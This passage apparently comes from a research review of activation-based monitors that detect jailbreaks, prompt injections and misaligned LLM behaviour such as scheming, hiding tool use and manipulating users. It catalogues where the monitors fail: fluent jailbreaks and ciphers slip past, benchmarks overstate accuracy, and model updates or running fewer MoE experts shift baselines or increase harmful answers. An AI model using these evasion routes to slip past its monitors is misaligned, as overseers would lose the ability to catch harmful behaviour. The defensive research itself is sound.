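The results behind these averages varied widely by task. On the five arithmetic tasks, AUROC averaged between 0.86 and 0.97 across detectors in both models. On the population task, it was 0.91 for Mistral but 0.49 for Llama, no better than chance. On sentiment, it was close to chance for both. Llama had learned the faulty rule for both population and sentiment, though not for some other tasks, so a failure to learn the rule does not explain the detectors' poor results on these two.

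More sophisticated detectors didn't solve the problem, because they mostly succeeded and failed on the same tasks. Across tasks and layers, the AUROC of Mahalanobis distance on activations had a correlation of 0.97 with that of the local outlier factor, and 0.99 with that of a count of new autoencoder features. A better predictor of success was how far apart the two kinds of prompt were in activation space:

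separation = ‖μ(Alice) − μ(Bob)‖² / total variance of the activations

No detector did well when this ratio was below 0.01, and few did badly when it was above 0.1. An operator can't calculate the ratio for an unknown attack, because the calculation requires examples of the attack.

The detectors also seem to have responded to the mode the model was in rather than specifically to its mistakes. For Mistral, Mahalanobis distance had an AUROC of 0.83 on questions where the faulty rule happened to give the right answer and 0.79 where it gave a wrong one. This is desirable in a detector of unusual reasons, but it also means that some flagged answers would be correct.

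EleutherAI's *MAD research update 2* calls the Llama results "discouraging" and says the team is giving the work lower priority. It concludes that models could develop practically important anomalous behaviour that the team's methods would not reliably detect. A quirky model's trained response to a name may be a subtler change than most jailbreaks cause, but these experiments show that a model can switch to a different way of answering while its activations stay within the usual range.

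### Seven kinds of failure

MAAD, a 2026 benchmark, covers a wider range of bad behaviour. Derya and Sunar cite it as finding that Mahalanobis distance on hidden states was the strongest baseline overall across seven kinds of failure. Feng, Srivastava and two colleagues, who created MAAD, later published MOOD in *Benchmarking and Improving Monitors for Out-Of-Distribution Alignment Failure in LLMs* (2026). MOOD also covers seven kinds of failure and appears to be a revised version of MAAD. In the MOOD paper, they tested Mahalanobis distance as an addition to a guard model.

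They trained the guard model on about 85,000 conversations labelled safe or unsafe, leaving out the seven kinds of failure that they would later test. They then fitted the mean and covariance to the final-layer activations of safe conversations only, and combined the two scores:

combined score = guard score + λ × Mahalanobis distance

They chose the largest λ that did not reduce detection of the familiar kinds of unsafe conversation. The table gives the percentage of each kind of failure caught by guard models built on Gemma 2 9B, with a threshold that flags 1% of familiar safe conversations. For the two right-hand columns, the distance was computed from different models' activations. "Pretrained" refers to Gemma before the researchers trained it as a guard.

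| Failure | Guard model alone | With distance, guard's activations | With distance, pretrained activations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jailbreaks | 46.3 | 64.7 | 50.0 |
| Lying about missing tools | 0.6 | 2.7 | 0.6 |
| Hiding tool use | 2.8 | 8.5 | 1.8 |
| Insecure code | 0.0 | 1.8 | 0.0 |
| Scheming | 37.1 | 47.7 | 37.3 |
| Extreme sycophancy | 49.9 | 53.8 | 51.1 |
| Trying to control the user | 82.7 | 87.8 | 83.8 |
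| Average of the seven | 31.3 | 38.1 | 32.1 |

(The averages in the paper are higher, at 38.8%, 44.8% and 39.4%, because they also include unsafe conversations of the familiar kind.)

Mahalanobis distance computed on the guard's activations improved detection of all seven failures, and of jailbreaks most. This is useful for an operator who already has a guard model, but the benefit depends on how many false alarms the operator accepts. On average in the paper, the distance improved detection by 12 percentage points when the threshold flagged 2% of safe conversations, but by only about one point when it flagged 0.5%.

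The right-hand column is the better test of detectors fitted only to ordinary inputs. The guard model had learned from labelled unsafe conversations which differences are relevant to safety, and the distance could benefit from that training. With activations from a model that lacked it, the average gain fell from 6.8 points to 0.8. Nearly all the benefit therefore seems to depend on labelled examples of harm, even though the distance itself is fitted to safe conversations. A deployed chat model has had some safety training, so its activations might do better than the pretrained model's, but Feng and colleagues did not test this.

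They also offer a possible reason why some failures were hard to detect. In a larger guard model, the activations of familiar conversations lay mostly along a single line running from safe to unsafe. Conversations showing sycophancy or attempts to control the user also lay near this line, although the guard had not been trained on such behaviour. Adding the distance increased the guard's detection of these conversations by a smaller proportion than its detection of failures whose activations lay far from the line. The researchers suggest that a model can discard distinctions that were irrelevant in training, so that quite new inputs produce activations similar to those of familiar ones.

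### Unusual inputs and attacks

An anomaly detector rests on the assumption that attacks are unusual and harmless inputs mostly aren't. Both halves can fail.

Feng and colleagues demonstrated the second by translating 500 harmless conversations into Swahili. The guard model alone flagged none of them. With Mahalanobis distance added, it flagged 98.4%, at a threshold that flagged only 1% of familiar safe conversations. Translation had made the conversations unlike the detector's training data, but no more dangerous. Adding 20 harmless Swahili conversations to the data used to fit the distance cut the rate to 7.6% and left detection of the failures unchanged. This repair needs little data, but someone must first notice the problem and confirm that the flagged conversations are harmless.

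An attack can also look ordinary. Someone might disguise a request for a dangerous synthesis as chemistry homework, with normal grammar and a normal subject, so that only the purpose is unusual. More generally, a jailbreak succeeds by getting the model to treat a harmful request like a harmless one. Derya and Sunar's distance-based detector, Representation Trajectory Verification, caught only 58% of PAIR's fluent jailbreaks, whose activations were close to those of harmless prompts.

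The same detector still caught every example of five of the nine standard attack types it faced, although it was calibrated without jailbreaks. WeightWatch did nearly as well against backdoors. Both read activations along deliberately chosen directions, the refusal direction for the first detector and the directions of fine-tuning for WeightWatch. Detectors that measured general unusualness had much more mixed results.

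Collecting more harmless data reduces false alarms, as it did for Swahili, but it will not help the detector catch fluent jailbreaks. It may make some harder to catch, because adding harmless role-play scripts to the ordinary inputs makes role-play jailbreaks look more ordinary too.

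## Experiments with detectors trained on known attacks

A detector trained on labelled attacks can learn which departures from the model's usual activity matter. It can learn to accept a harmless prompt in Swahili and to detect a small shift that a general distance measure would miss. But it may instead learn to recognise the style of the dataset the attacks came from.

### A classifier for every layer

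*Jailbreaking Leaves a Trace* trains a separate classifier on each layer of a model. The researchers run a set of prompts through the model and stack one layer's activations in a three-dimensional array X, whose axes are the prompt n, the token position t and the entry j of the activation. They then approximate X as a sum of 20 simple patterns:

X(n, t, j) ≈ Σ aᵣ(n)·bᵣ(t)·cᵣ(j), for r from 1 to 20

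Here cᵣ is a direction in activation space, bᵣ gives its strength at each position, and aᵣ(n) measures how much of the pattern prompt n contains. The classifier therefore receives only 20 numbers per prompt.

The researchers tested eight models, including versions of Llama, Mistral and GPT-J, and the classifiers had high F1 scores on all of them, even in early layers. They conclude that models encode adversarial intent soon after reading the input. But early layers mostly represent local features of the text, so the classifiers may just be detecting how jailbreaks are worded. The classifiers also worked on base models, which have had no safety training.

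To see how jailbreaks affect attention, the researchers averaged the attention maps across all heads and prompts in each group and subtracted one average from the other. The differences were confined to certain parts of the map, which they take as evidence that jailbreaks redirect attention at particular tokens rather than disrupting it generally. This is plausible, but a given position holds different words in different prompts. They also padded short prompts to a common length, so a difference in typical length between the groups could have contributed to the pattern.

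The paper gives no false positive rate for detection. Its best-known figures are for an intervention, in which skipping suspicious layers stopped 78 of 100 jailbreaks and disrupted 6 of 100 harmless prompts. A jailbreak counted as stopped even if the answer was incoherent. The test jailbreaks came from the same public collection as the training jailbreaks, and none came from PAIR or automated suffix searches, so the study provides little evidence about unfamiliar attacks.

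### Separating the goal from the framing

In *Hiding in Plain Text*, Farzam, Behabahani and colleagues (2026) tried to stop their detector, FrameShield, from depending on the subject of a request. They distinguish a prompt's goal from its framing. For example, someone who wants a guide to cheating in online exams might frame the request as research for a film script.

GPT-4.1 rewrote prompts by changing either the goal or the framing and keeping the other the same. Some prompts with harmless goals also had elaborate framings, such as a film script about protecting creative work from piracy. The tests of SAFEx and RouteScan lacked harmless prompts of this kind. The resulting 6,269 prompts form about 87,000 pairs with a shared goal and 89,000 with a shared framing.

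A small network then turns an activation into a goal vector g and a framing vector f. Training minimises

loss = contrastive loss + 0.5 × average of (g·f)² + reconstruction error

The contrastive loss is low when prompts with the same framing have similar framing vectors and prompts with different framings have different ones, and likewise for goals. The middle term discourages overlap between g and f. The last term makes the network keep enough information to rebuild the activation.

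FrameShield is an anomaly detector that runs on the framing vector f. Known attacks help determine what it measures, but it learns what is normal only from about 1,200 harmless prompts. It rescales their framing vectors so that every direction has equal variance, then ignores the directions that originally accounted for 80% of the variance. It scores a new prompt by adding up its squared deviations in the remaining directions. The threshold is meant to flag about 5% of harmless prompts.

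Framing and goal are only partly separated. In Llama 3 8B, framing explained 22% of the variance in f, and the goal explained 18%. FrameShield may depend on this overlap, because a pure measure of framing couldn't distinguish a harmful film script from a harmless one. Farzam and colleagues deliberately allow some overlap for a similar reason.

When FrameShield read the final layer, its accuracy ranged from 58% to 82% across eight models. Using 250 labelled prompts to choose the layer raised the range to 74% to 94%, better than the earlier defence JBShield on every model. Farzam and colleagues don't report false positive rates, but the rates can be calculated from accuracy and F1 if half the test prompts were harmless. On that assumption, the final-layer version caught about two thirds of jailbreaks in Llama 3 8B and flagged fewer than 10% of harmless prompts. In Llama 2 7B, it flagged about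 80% of harmless prompts.

The researchers also fitted the detector to some categories of goal, such as fraud, and tested it on others. With the chosen layer, accuracy fell in five models and rose in three. The best result fell furthest, from 94% to 65% in Qwen2.5-7B. A change of goal should hardly affect a detector that had isolated framing. The framings all came from one jailbreak collection, a set of harmless prompts, or GPT-4.1's variations on them, so the test didn't include anything as different as a cipher.

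### Following the answer as the model writes it

A prompt can disguise its purpose, but a harmful answer has to contain the harmful material. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *TrajGuard*, therefore monitor activations while the model is answering. They fit one region of activation space to 8,000 harmless instructions and another to 10,000 malicious ones, with no jailbreaks in either. At each of eight layers, they compute

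r = distance to the harmless region − distance to the malicious region

using Mahalanobis distance. Suppose an odd but harmless text is at a distance of 30 from the harmless region and 31 from the malicious one. A detector fitted only to ordinary inputs would probably flag it, but r is −1, so TrajGuard would not. A state at distances of 9 and 7 is much less unusual, but its r of 2 is more suspicious.

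TrajGuard averages r over the last eight tokens and the eight layers, leaving out extreme values, and smooths the result r̄:

p = 0.8·p(previous) + 0.2·r̄

TrajGuard raises an alert when p stays at or above the threshold for three consecutive tokens. If r̄ jumped from zero to twice the threshold and stayed there, p would reach the threshold at the fourth token and the alert would come at the sixth. TrajGuard then pauses the answer and prompts a language model, by default the one being monitored, to judge whether the text so far is safe. If the verdict is "safe", TrajGuard resets p to zero and the answer continues.

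At the end of the prompt, the activations of jailbreaks often overlapped with those of harmless requests. The jailbreaks' activations moved towards the region of malicious requests as the model answered, almost immediately in Vicuna-7B but only after more than 37 tokens in Llama-2-7B. The table gives the percentage of attacks that succeeded, averaged over 12 types of jailbreak. Qwen3Guard is a guard model that reads only the prompt.

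| Model | No defence | Qwen3Guard | TrajGuard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 52 | 7 | 2 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 57 | 8 | 4 |
| Mistral-7B | 75 | 9 | 10 |
| Vicuna-7B | 75 | 8 | 5 |

These are good results on unseen attacks. The researchers used a separate set of jailbreaks to help choose the layers, but it shared no prompts or templates with the test set. Ciphers were among the hardest attacks to stop, and TrajGuard reduced their average success rate from 29% to 14%.

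It is less clear how much of this success comes from the activations. On harmless prompts for Vicuna-7B, the full system added one percentage point to the false positive rate, but without the language model's verdict it added 18.4 points. Liu and colleagues set the threshold so that only 0.5% of scores from harmless answers would exceed it. But an answer of up to 128 tokens produces many scores, so a much larger share of answers can trigger an alert.

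They also tried asking for a verdict every 40 tokens without monitoring activations. This gave the same false positive rate but added 750 milliseconds per answer instead of 190. They don't report how many attacks this version stopped, so the clearest benefit of monitoring activations is that the system needs fewer verdicts.

### Holding out a whole dataset

Researchers usually test a classifier on held-out prompts from the datasets it was trained on. *When Benchmarks Lie* (Fomin, 2026) shows that this can overstate how well the classifier works on other datasets. Fomin combined 18 public datasets, with about 105,000 prompts, and trained a logistic regression on the final-layer activations of Llama-3.1-8B at the last token of the user's message. AUROC was 0.996 in ordinary cross-validation, which repeatedly sets aside a random fifth of the prompts for testing, but fell to 0.912 when he held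 out one whole dataset at a time. The drop was 8.0 points for Gemma-3-27B and over 15 for two small Qwen models.

The next table shows accuracy, in per cent, for the six datasets that have official test sets. The two columns use different samples from each dataset, so the differences are approximate.

| Dataset | Contents | Rest of dataset in training | Whole dataset held out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mosscap | attempts to extract a password | 99.5 | 79.4 |
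| jayavibhav | attacks and harmless prompts | 94.5 | 69.1 |
| qualifire | attacks and harmless prompts | 95.8 | 77.8 |
| Enron | ordinary business emails | 99.2 | 82.6 |
| safeguard | attacks and harmless prompts | 97.9 | 96.7 |
| deepset | attacks and harmless prompts | 80.2 | 77.7 |

The false positive rate on the Enron emails, all of which are harmless, rose from 0.8% to 17.4%. The best threshold also varied from 0.01 to 0.73 between datasets, and an operator couldn't know in advance which threshold would suit a new source of traffic. Success on one model also didn't guarantee success on another. With InjecAgent's tool-result injections held out, the Llama probe caught 98.9% of them and the probe for Qwen-3.5-2B caught none.

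The make-up of the benchmark makes the high cross-validation score easier to understand. Six datasets contain only attacks and five contain only harmless prompts. A rule that scored each prompt only by its dataset's share of attacks would have an AUROC of about 0.97, based on the published sizes and shares.

A near-perfect score on such a benchmark therefore shows that the activations contain enough information to tell these collections apart. It is also decent evidence that the probe would catch more attacks of the same kind from the same source. But it doesn't show that the probe responds to the attacks themselves rather than to other differences between the collections, or that its threshold would work on other traffic.

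*False Sense of Security* (2025) found an even larger drop with less varied training data. A probe for Gemma-3-27B, trained with a single collection of harmful prompts, had perfect accuracy on new prompts similar to its training data. But it recognised only 16.5% of the harmful requests in HarmBench and 21.7% of those in AdvBench, and it misclassified about a fifth of the harmless prompts from Dolly, a public set of instructions.

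When Fomin held out each of these two collections of harmful requests in turn, the probe caught 42.8% of HarmBench and 90.8% of AdvBench. This suggests that variety in training helps, although the studies used different models. Similarity also matters, as the share of harmful requests caught fell from 71% to 45% when Fomin held out both collections together.

### Features that identify the dataset

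Fomin also trained a classifier to predict which dataset each prompt came from. It was right 89.1% of the time using final-layer activations and 96.6% using sparse autoencoder features, whereas always guessing the same dataset would hardly ever be right.

To find the features responsible, he compared each feature's weight w in the full attack classifier with its weight when dataset i was missing from training:

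retention = smallest value, over all i, of w(without i) / w

A feature whose weight fell from 2.0 to 0.5 when one dataset was removed would have a retention of 0.25. Of the 50 features with the largest weights, 14 had a retention below 0.5. Eight of these barely distinguished attacks from harmless prompts in general, as would be expected of features that respond to things like email formatting. The other six were more active on attacks, but most of their weight still depended on a single dataset.

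Mosscap accounted for the most such features. All its prompts come with the same system prompt about keeping a password secret, so a classifier could learn to treat that text as a sign of an attack. An operator who used similar wording for a legitimate purpose might then get many false alarms.

Deleting the 14 features hardly changed performance on held-out datasets, because other features carried much the same information. Fomin therefore doesn't claim that the 14 features cause the gap. He next removed the 16 activation directions that best identified the datasets. Average accuracy on held-out datasets fell by 1.75 points, whereas removing random directions made almost no difference. Detection of one set of email injections improved by 21 points, but detection of InjecAgent attacks fell by 34. So some of the information that identifies a dataset also helps identify attacks. None of the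 seven remedies he tried closed the gap.

David and Fomin (2026), in *Prompted to Discriminate*, added a short instruction after the user's message, asking the model to classify the input as malicious or benign, and read the activations at the end of that instruction. On held-out datasets, this raised average AUROC by 3.8 points for Llama-3.1-8B, 3.2 for Gemma-4-12B and 0.6 for Qwen3.5-9B. An instruction to classify the input as "A" or "B", with no explanation of either label, worked about as well, so the benefit seems to come from preparing the model to classify rather than from telling it what an attack is.

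### A probe that transferred from synthetic to real data

McKenzie, Pawar and colleagues (2025) reached a more optimistic conclusion in *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes*. Their target was high-stakes conversations rather than attacks. A conversation is high-stakes if the model's output could have serious real-world consequences, so a patient asking for medical advice would count, even with no bad intent.

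One study trained probes on a single layer of Llama-3.3-70B, using only conversations written by GPT-4o. In early versions of this data, a few telling words were enough to distinguish the classes, so the researchers had GPT-4o first invent situations and then write messages about them in varied tones, lengths and languages. They also removed many examples that a simple word-counting classifier could label too easily. On six outside datasets, including medical notes, mental-health posts and conversations with tools, the probes' mean AUROC was above 0.91.

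However, the best probe caught only 43% of high-stakes conversations at a false positive rate of 1%, compared with 55% for the best language model used as a monitor. Single words could mislead the probe. It flagged a message about collecting a food delivery through the emergency exit, but no longer did so after the researchers deleted "emergency". Phrases such as "responsible money laundering" could make it miss a real problem.

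### Why the two studies seem to disagree

Fomin presents an AUROC of 0.912 as a warning, while McKenzie and colleagues present almost the same AUROC as robust generalisation. Much of the disagreement is about what to compare the figure with. Fomin compares it with the 0.996 from cross-validation.

The two figures also measure different things, because McKenzie and colleagues averaged the AUROCs of separate datasets, while Fomin pooled all the scores. Suppose a harmless prompt scores 0.1 and an attack scores 0.3 in one dataset, and a harmless prompt scores 0.5 and an attack scores 0.8 in another. Each dataset has an AUROC of 1, but when the scores are pooled, the attack at 0.3 ranks below the harmless prompt at 0.5, and the AUROC is 0.75. The pooled figure is more relevant to an operator who needs a single threshold for mixed traffic, and a high one is harder to achieve.

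Results probably also depend on what the detector is trained to detect. Whether a conversation is high-stakes depends largely on its subject, which most users have no reason to hide, whereas attackers often hide their purpose. Attack datasets also define "malicious" differently, with examples ranging from extracting a password to asking for a weapon, while GPT-4o applied one standard to all the training and test data on high-stakes conversations. The researchers also discarded ambiguous cases, which made the test easier.

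Training design may be just as important. In the high-stakes study, GPT-4o wrote both the high-stakes and the low-stakes examples, so a probe couldn't use the author's style to tell them apart. Lv and colleagues similarly paired each harmful prompt with a harmless rewrite for RouteScan. In Fomin's benchmark, many of the attacks and harmless prompts come from separate collections. His probe also read only a single token. Probes of that design did consistently poorly in the high-stakes study, and the best ones combined information from the whole conversation. No experiment has varied these factors one at a time, so their relative importance is unknown.

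McKenzie and colleagues noticeably improved their probe with as few as 32 labelled conversations from the setting where it would run, half of them high-stakes. An operator could collect 16 high-stakes conversations fairly easily, but might not have 16 examples of a new jailbreak until attackers had been using it for some time.

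## False alarms: calculations and tests on harmless inputs

Attacks are rare on most services, so most of a detector's alarms can be false even if it rarely flags harmless inputs. Suppose a service receives a million requests, 100 of which are attacks, and its detector catches 90 of the attacks. The table shows the outcome at four false positive rates.

| False positive rate | True alarms | False alarms | Share of alarms that are real |
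|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 90 | about 10,000 | 0.9% |
| 0.1% | 90 | about 1,000 | 8% |
| 0.05% | 90 | about 500 | 15% |
| 0.01% | 90 | about 100 | 47% |

RouteScan's implied rate of about 16% would produce some 160,000 false alarms. The general formula is

share of alarms that are real = t·q / (t·q + f·(1 − q))

where q is the share of requests that are attacks, t is the share of attacks caught and f is the false positive rate. The result depends heavily on q, which operators rarely know. With 1,000 attacks per million requests instead of 100, a 1% false positive rate would make 8% of alarms real.

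Whether 15% precision is good enough depends on what happens after an alarm. Human reviewers could read the 590 flagged conversations, and running a slower automatic check on them would hardly inconvenience users. Automatically banning the accounts would be unacceptable, because about 500 of the 590 requests were harmless.

### Two detectors in a row

A cascade can reach 0.05% with two detectors that are individually much worse. In the same example, suppose that a cheap first stage flags 5% of harmless requests, or about 50,000, and passes them to a costlier second stage. If the second stage wrongly confirms 1% of those, about 500 false alarms remain:

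0.05 × 0.01 = 0.0005, or 0.05%

The more compute-intensive second stage has to run on only about 5% of the traffic. However, an attack raises an alarm only if both stages flag it. Together they would catch about 90% of attacks if, for example, the first stage caught 95% and the second caught 95% of those that reached it.

The second stage's 1% false positive rate must hold for the harmless requests that the first stage flags, which are the ones that look most like attacks. Measuring it on ordinary traffic may give a misleadingly low figure. Suppose the second stage would flag 1% of all harmless requests, and the first stage flags 5%, including all of that 1%. The second stage then wrongly flags a fifth of the harmless requests it receives, and the cascade's false positive rate is 1%, no better than that of the second stage alone. Developers should therefore test the second stage on harmless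 requests that the first stage has flagged.

TrajGuard is a cascade in which an activation monitor flags prompts and a language model then checks them. The drop in false alarms after this check for Vicuna-7B suggests that the language model wrongly confirmed the alarm for about one in 18 of the harmless prompts that reached it.

Measuring such low rates takes a lot of data. If a detector's actual false positive rate is 0.05%, a test on 1,000 harmless prompts has a 61% chance of producing no false alarms.

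Agents complicate the calculation because a monitor may check one task many times. If a task involves 20 independent checks, each with a 1% chance of a false alarm, the chance of at least one false alarm is 1 − 0.99²⁰, or about 18%. Real checks on the same task are probably correlated, which lowers the figure, but we can't calculate by how much from the rate per check alone. Gao (2026), in *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies*, therefore argues for measuring false alarms per task. On AgentDojo, thresholds that Gao set for a 10% false alarm rate produced rates between 18.7% and 20.0% on the test data. One monitor had an AUROC of 0.922 but caught none of 38 positive cases at the threshold set for a 5% false alarm rate.

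### Harmless prompts that look malicious

A detector can perform well on ordinary prompts but badly on harmless ones that contain alarming words, such as a question about how to make a bomb-shaped cake. In *Defending Jailbreak Attacks on Large Language Models via Manifold Trajectory Kinetics*, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) tested several detectors on such prompts from OR-Bench, a collection of harmless requests that models tend to refuse. They set each detector's threshold to flag about 5% of ordinary prompts. The attacks came from GCG, a standard automated search for adversarial suffixes.

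They then added harmless OR-Bench prompts to each detector's training data and repeated the test. The table gives percentages before and after. MTK, their own detector, appears only under "after" because its standard version already uses OR-Bench prompts.

| Detector | What it examines | Attacks caught, before | OR-Bench flagged, before | Attacks caught, after | OR-Bench flagged, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
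| SelfDefend | a second language model's verdict | 99 | 55 | 99 | 26 |
| HSF | final-layer activations | 38 | 32 | 23 | 27 |
| Gradient Cuff | gradients | 90 | 12 | 85 | 8 |
| GradSafe | gradients | 71 | 9 | 67 | 8 |
| HiddenDetect | similarity to a refusal direction | 83 | 6 | 80 | 4 |
| SmoothLLM | answers to altered copies of the prompt | 95 | 4 | 81 | 2 |
| SaP | position in one layer's activation space | 73 | 3 | 41 | 1 |
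| MTK | neighbours at every layer | – | – | 95 | 2 |

The false positive rate rose steeply for SelfDefend and HSF, roughly doubled for the two gradient methods, and hardly changed for the other three detectors. These results are more mixed than the sharp rise for most detectors that Zhang and colleagues describe. A detector that reads activations can therefore raise few false alarms on harmless inputs with alarming words, but not all such detectors do, as HSF's steep rise shows.

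SelfDefend's results also show how a cascade can raise more false alarms than the rates on ordinary prompts suggest. SelfDefend flagged 4% of ordinary prompts. If it flagged the same share of the prompts a first stage sent it, it would reduce a 5% false alarm rate to 0.2%. If the first stage sent it only prompts like those in OR-Bench, the combined rate would be 2.75%.

### Manifold Trajectory Kinetics

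MTK (Manifold Trajectory Kinetics) tracks which known prompts a new prompt resembles as it passes through the model's layers. Zhang and colleagues expected a jailbreak to resemble harmful requests in some layers and harmless ones in others, because it contains both a harmful request and text that persuades the model to answer.

MTK starts with a reference bank of 800 harmless and 800 malicious prompts, none of them jailbreaks. For each one, it stores the last token's activation at every layer. At each layer, it then ranks all 1,600 reference prompts by their distance from a new prompt. If the two nearest are malicious and the third is harmless, for example, the nearest harmless prompt has rank 3. To reduce noise, MTK averages the ranks of the ten nearest harmless prompts, so the lowest possible value is 5.5.

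This gives one number per layer. An isolation forest, fitted only to the sequences from harmless prompts, then scores the new sequence. The forest repeatedly splits the data at random and treats a point as anomalous if few splits separate it from the rest. The operator sets the threshold from the scores of harmless prompts.

Across four models and ten types of jailbreak, MTK had the highest AUROC in 31 of 40 comparisons with seven other detectors, and its average AUROC on Llama-2-7B was 0.94. Its detection rate drops sharply when the operator allows fewer false alarms. It caught 93% of GCG attacks at a false positive rate of 5%, 74% at 1% and 19% at 0.1%. In the example with 100 attacks per million requests, the 0.1% setting would give 19 true alarms and about 1,000 false ones. MTK looks more useful as the first stage of a cascade, where a 5% false positive rate may be acceptable.

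The 2% false-alarm rate on OR-Bench is probably optimistic. The test prompts came from OR-Bench, and so did a quarter of the harmless reference prompts. MTK also flagged fewer OR-Bench prompts than ordinary ones (2% versus 5%), which suggests that it had learned what OR-Bench prompts look like. The other detectors had the same advantage after the extra training, so MTK still compares well with them. But a test on harmless, alarming-sounding prompts from a different collection would give a better estimate of the false-alarm rate in deployment.

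The size and source of the reference data both affect detection. Average AUROC on three attacks against Llama-2-7B was 0.938 with 800 harmless and 800 malicious reference prompts, 0.838 with 200 of each, and 0.906 with 1,600 of each, so a larger set doesn't necessarily help. With malicious prompts from the SafeRLHF collection, AUROC was 0.929 when the harmless prompts came from Dolly and 0.818 when they came from UltraChat. Zhang and colleagues don't report how these changes affected false positive rates.

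Zhang and colleagues also tested MTK on harmless image-and-text prompts that look malicious. It flagged 1.4% of them for one vision-language model and 7.3% for another. The six other detectors flagged between 11.5% and 44.5%.

### Running fewer experts

A model's internal record can also change because the operator changes how the model runs. MoE models generate text faster if the router picks fewer experts per token, and an operator can make this change in vLLM with a single setting. In *SafeStart*, Potraghloo, Shokoufa and colleagues (2026) studied what happens when an operator keeps about two thirds of the usual number of experts.

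Each model received 472 harmful requests inside a template that forbids apologies and disclaimers, and a guard model labeled the answers. The table shows the percentage of requests that received a harmful answer.

| Model | All experts | About two thirds | Change in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen1.5-MoE | 46.6 | 65.0 | +18.4 |
| OLMoE | 24.2 | 33.7 | +9.5 |
| DeepSeek-V2-Lite | 43.6 | 50.2 | +6.6 |
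| Ling-lite-1.5 | 41.7 | 42.5 | +0.8 |
| gpt-oss-20b | 6.6 | 6.0 | −0.6 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 10.0 | 5.8 | −4.2 |
| Moonlight-16B | 86.9 | 81.6 | −5.3 |

Rerunning an unchanged model changed the total by up to 2.75 points. The increases in the first three rows are statistically significant. Human annotators who counted only clearly harmful answers found smaller increases of 13.6 points for Qwen1.5-MoE and 2.5 points for DeepSeek-V2-Lite, and the second was not significant. Scores on MMLU, a general knowledge test, fell by at most 1.8 points, so an operator who checked only accuracy would have missed the problem.

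Most of the harm from running fewer experts occurs while the model processes the prompt and generates its first few tokens. In Qwen1.5-MoE, 92 of the 101 answers that turned harmful already differed from the original at the first token. With fewer experts, the activation of the last prompt token moved along the refusal direction towards the harmless side. Restoring its position along that direction removed 97% of the increase in harmful answers due to the first token. The researchers' remedy, SafeStart, runs all experts for the prompt and the first eight generated tokens and fewer afterwards. It brought the change in harmful answers to between −0.6 and +1.3 points in the three affected models and kept at least 85% of the speed gain at moderate batch sizes.

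Potraghloo and colleagues didn't test a detector, but the change would disturb a routing baseline. A layer of Qwen1.5-MoE normally uses four experts per token. An expert ranked first for every token receives 25% of the assignments, as does one ranked fourth for every token. After a cut to three experts, their shares become 33% and zero. An anomaly detector with the old baseline could then flag many harmless requests. A detector that reads the refusal direction might instead score harmful requests as less suspicious, just as the model becomes more likely to answer them.

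An operator therefore needs a separate baseline for each number of experts. With SafeStart, a monitor of the prompt could keep its old baseline, but a monitor of the answer would need a new one from the ninth token on. Some other methods choose experts partly according to which other requests the processor is handling, so the same prompt could go to different experts at busy and quiet times.

### Fine-tuning and model updates

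Fine-tuning also changes routing, even when the router's weights stay fixed. In *Exploiting Structural Memorization for Expert Pathway Recovery in Distributed Fine-Tuning*, Wang, Li and Li (2026) fine-tuned four MoE models with frozen routers and measured each expert's share of tokens before and after. Each training set produced a characteristic pattern, which they call an expert-utilisation signature. Routing changed because fine-tuning had altered the activations that reached the routers.

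Training the attention blocks changed routing most in the first and last layers, while training only the experts changed it less and more evenly across layers. A routing monitor that covers only the middle layers might therefore need refitting less often, though nobody seems to have tested this.

Wang and colleagues also measured how much data it takes to estimate a signature. Estimates from 1,000 or more samples had a correlation of at least 0.98 with those from a much larger sample, so an operator could re-estimate the average routing pattern after an update with fairly little data. Setting a strict threshold takes more data, because it depends on the most unusual harmless prompts. With 1,000 prompts, a threshold for a 0.1% false positive rate depends on a single prompt's score.

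Duan (2026), in *Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?*, trained activation probes on two models, modified the models and tested the same probes again. Quantisation, which stores a model's numbers less precisely to save memory, reduced AUROC by 0.05 or more in only 1% to 3% of cases. Common methods of lightweight fine-tuning caused a drop that large in 43% to 54% of cases. *Relative Representations Enable Portable White-Box Monitoring Across Language Models* (2026) reports the same contrast for probes tested on XSTest.

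AUROC can miss a rise in false alarms. If a model update raises every score by the same amount, the ranking of prompts stays the same, and so does AUROC, but more harmless prompts cross a fixed threshold. In *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates*, Shire and Kim (2026) set a probe's threshold to flag 1% of harmless prompts, then replaced the model with a later version and left the probe and threshold unchanged. When they replaced the base version of Mistral-7B with its chat version, the false positive rate rose from 1.01% to 15.12%, while AUROC fell by less than 0.006. At another layer, the probe flagged 48% of XSTest's harmless questions, up from 5%.

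That is an extreme case, and few operators would replace a base model with a chat model and keep the same detector. Updates from one chat model to the next are more realistic, and their effects varied. The false positive rate slightly more than doubled between the chat versions of Llama 3 and Llama 3.1. Between two chat versions of Mistral-7B, it fell by about 95%, but the share of harmful prompts caught also fell, from 74% to 37%. An operator might welcome the drop in alarms without realising that the detector had stopped working properly. Several other updates made little difference.

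Safety training can increase false positives much more than general instruction training. When Shire and Kim fine-tuned the base version of Mistral-7B for 25 steps on a safety dataset, the false positive rate at the worst-affected layer rose to 21 times its target, compared with 1.6 times after 25 steps on general instructions.

### The same model on different software

Routing can differ even when the weights and settings are identical. Computers round the result of each addition, so adding the same numbers in a different order can give a slightly different total. The order depends on the software, the hardware and how many requests the system processes together. The difference is usually negligible, but it can change which experts the router selects when their scores are nearly equal. *Miles v0.1* (2026) gives the example of a token that goes to experts 2 and 7 in one system and to experts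 2 and 8 in another.

Ma, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Stabilizing MoE Reinforcement Learning by Aligning Training and Inference Routers*, measured how often a model's routers choose different experts when the same text is run through different software. They had Qwen3-30B-A3B answer 2,048 maths problems on the inference engine SGLang, then ran the same text through the training software Megatron. About 10% of the routers' decisions differed, and 94% of tokens went to a different expert in at least one layer.

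These figures are probably less serious for monitoring than they sound. The model picks eight experts per token in each layer. If a typical disagreement replaces only one of the eight, about 1.3% of all assignments change, and many of the swaps should cancel out when a monitor counts assignments over a long prompt. A detector that follows each token's exact path would be affected much more, since almost every path would change. Ma and colleagues attribute such disagreements partly to changing batch sizes and numerical precision, but give no separate figures for either. It would be safer to collect the baseline on the same engine that serves users.

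Probes seem to tolerate this kind of noise well. When Shire and Kim ran one model on two types of GPU, the activations were identical at only one of 17 layers, yet the false positive rate changed by less than 0.3% of its value at every layer.

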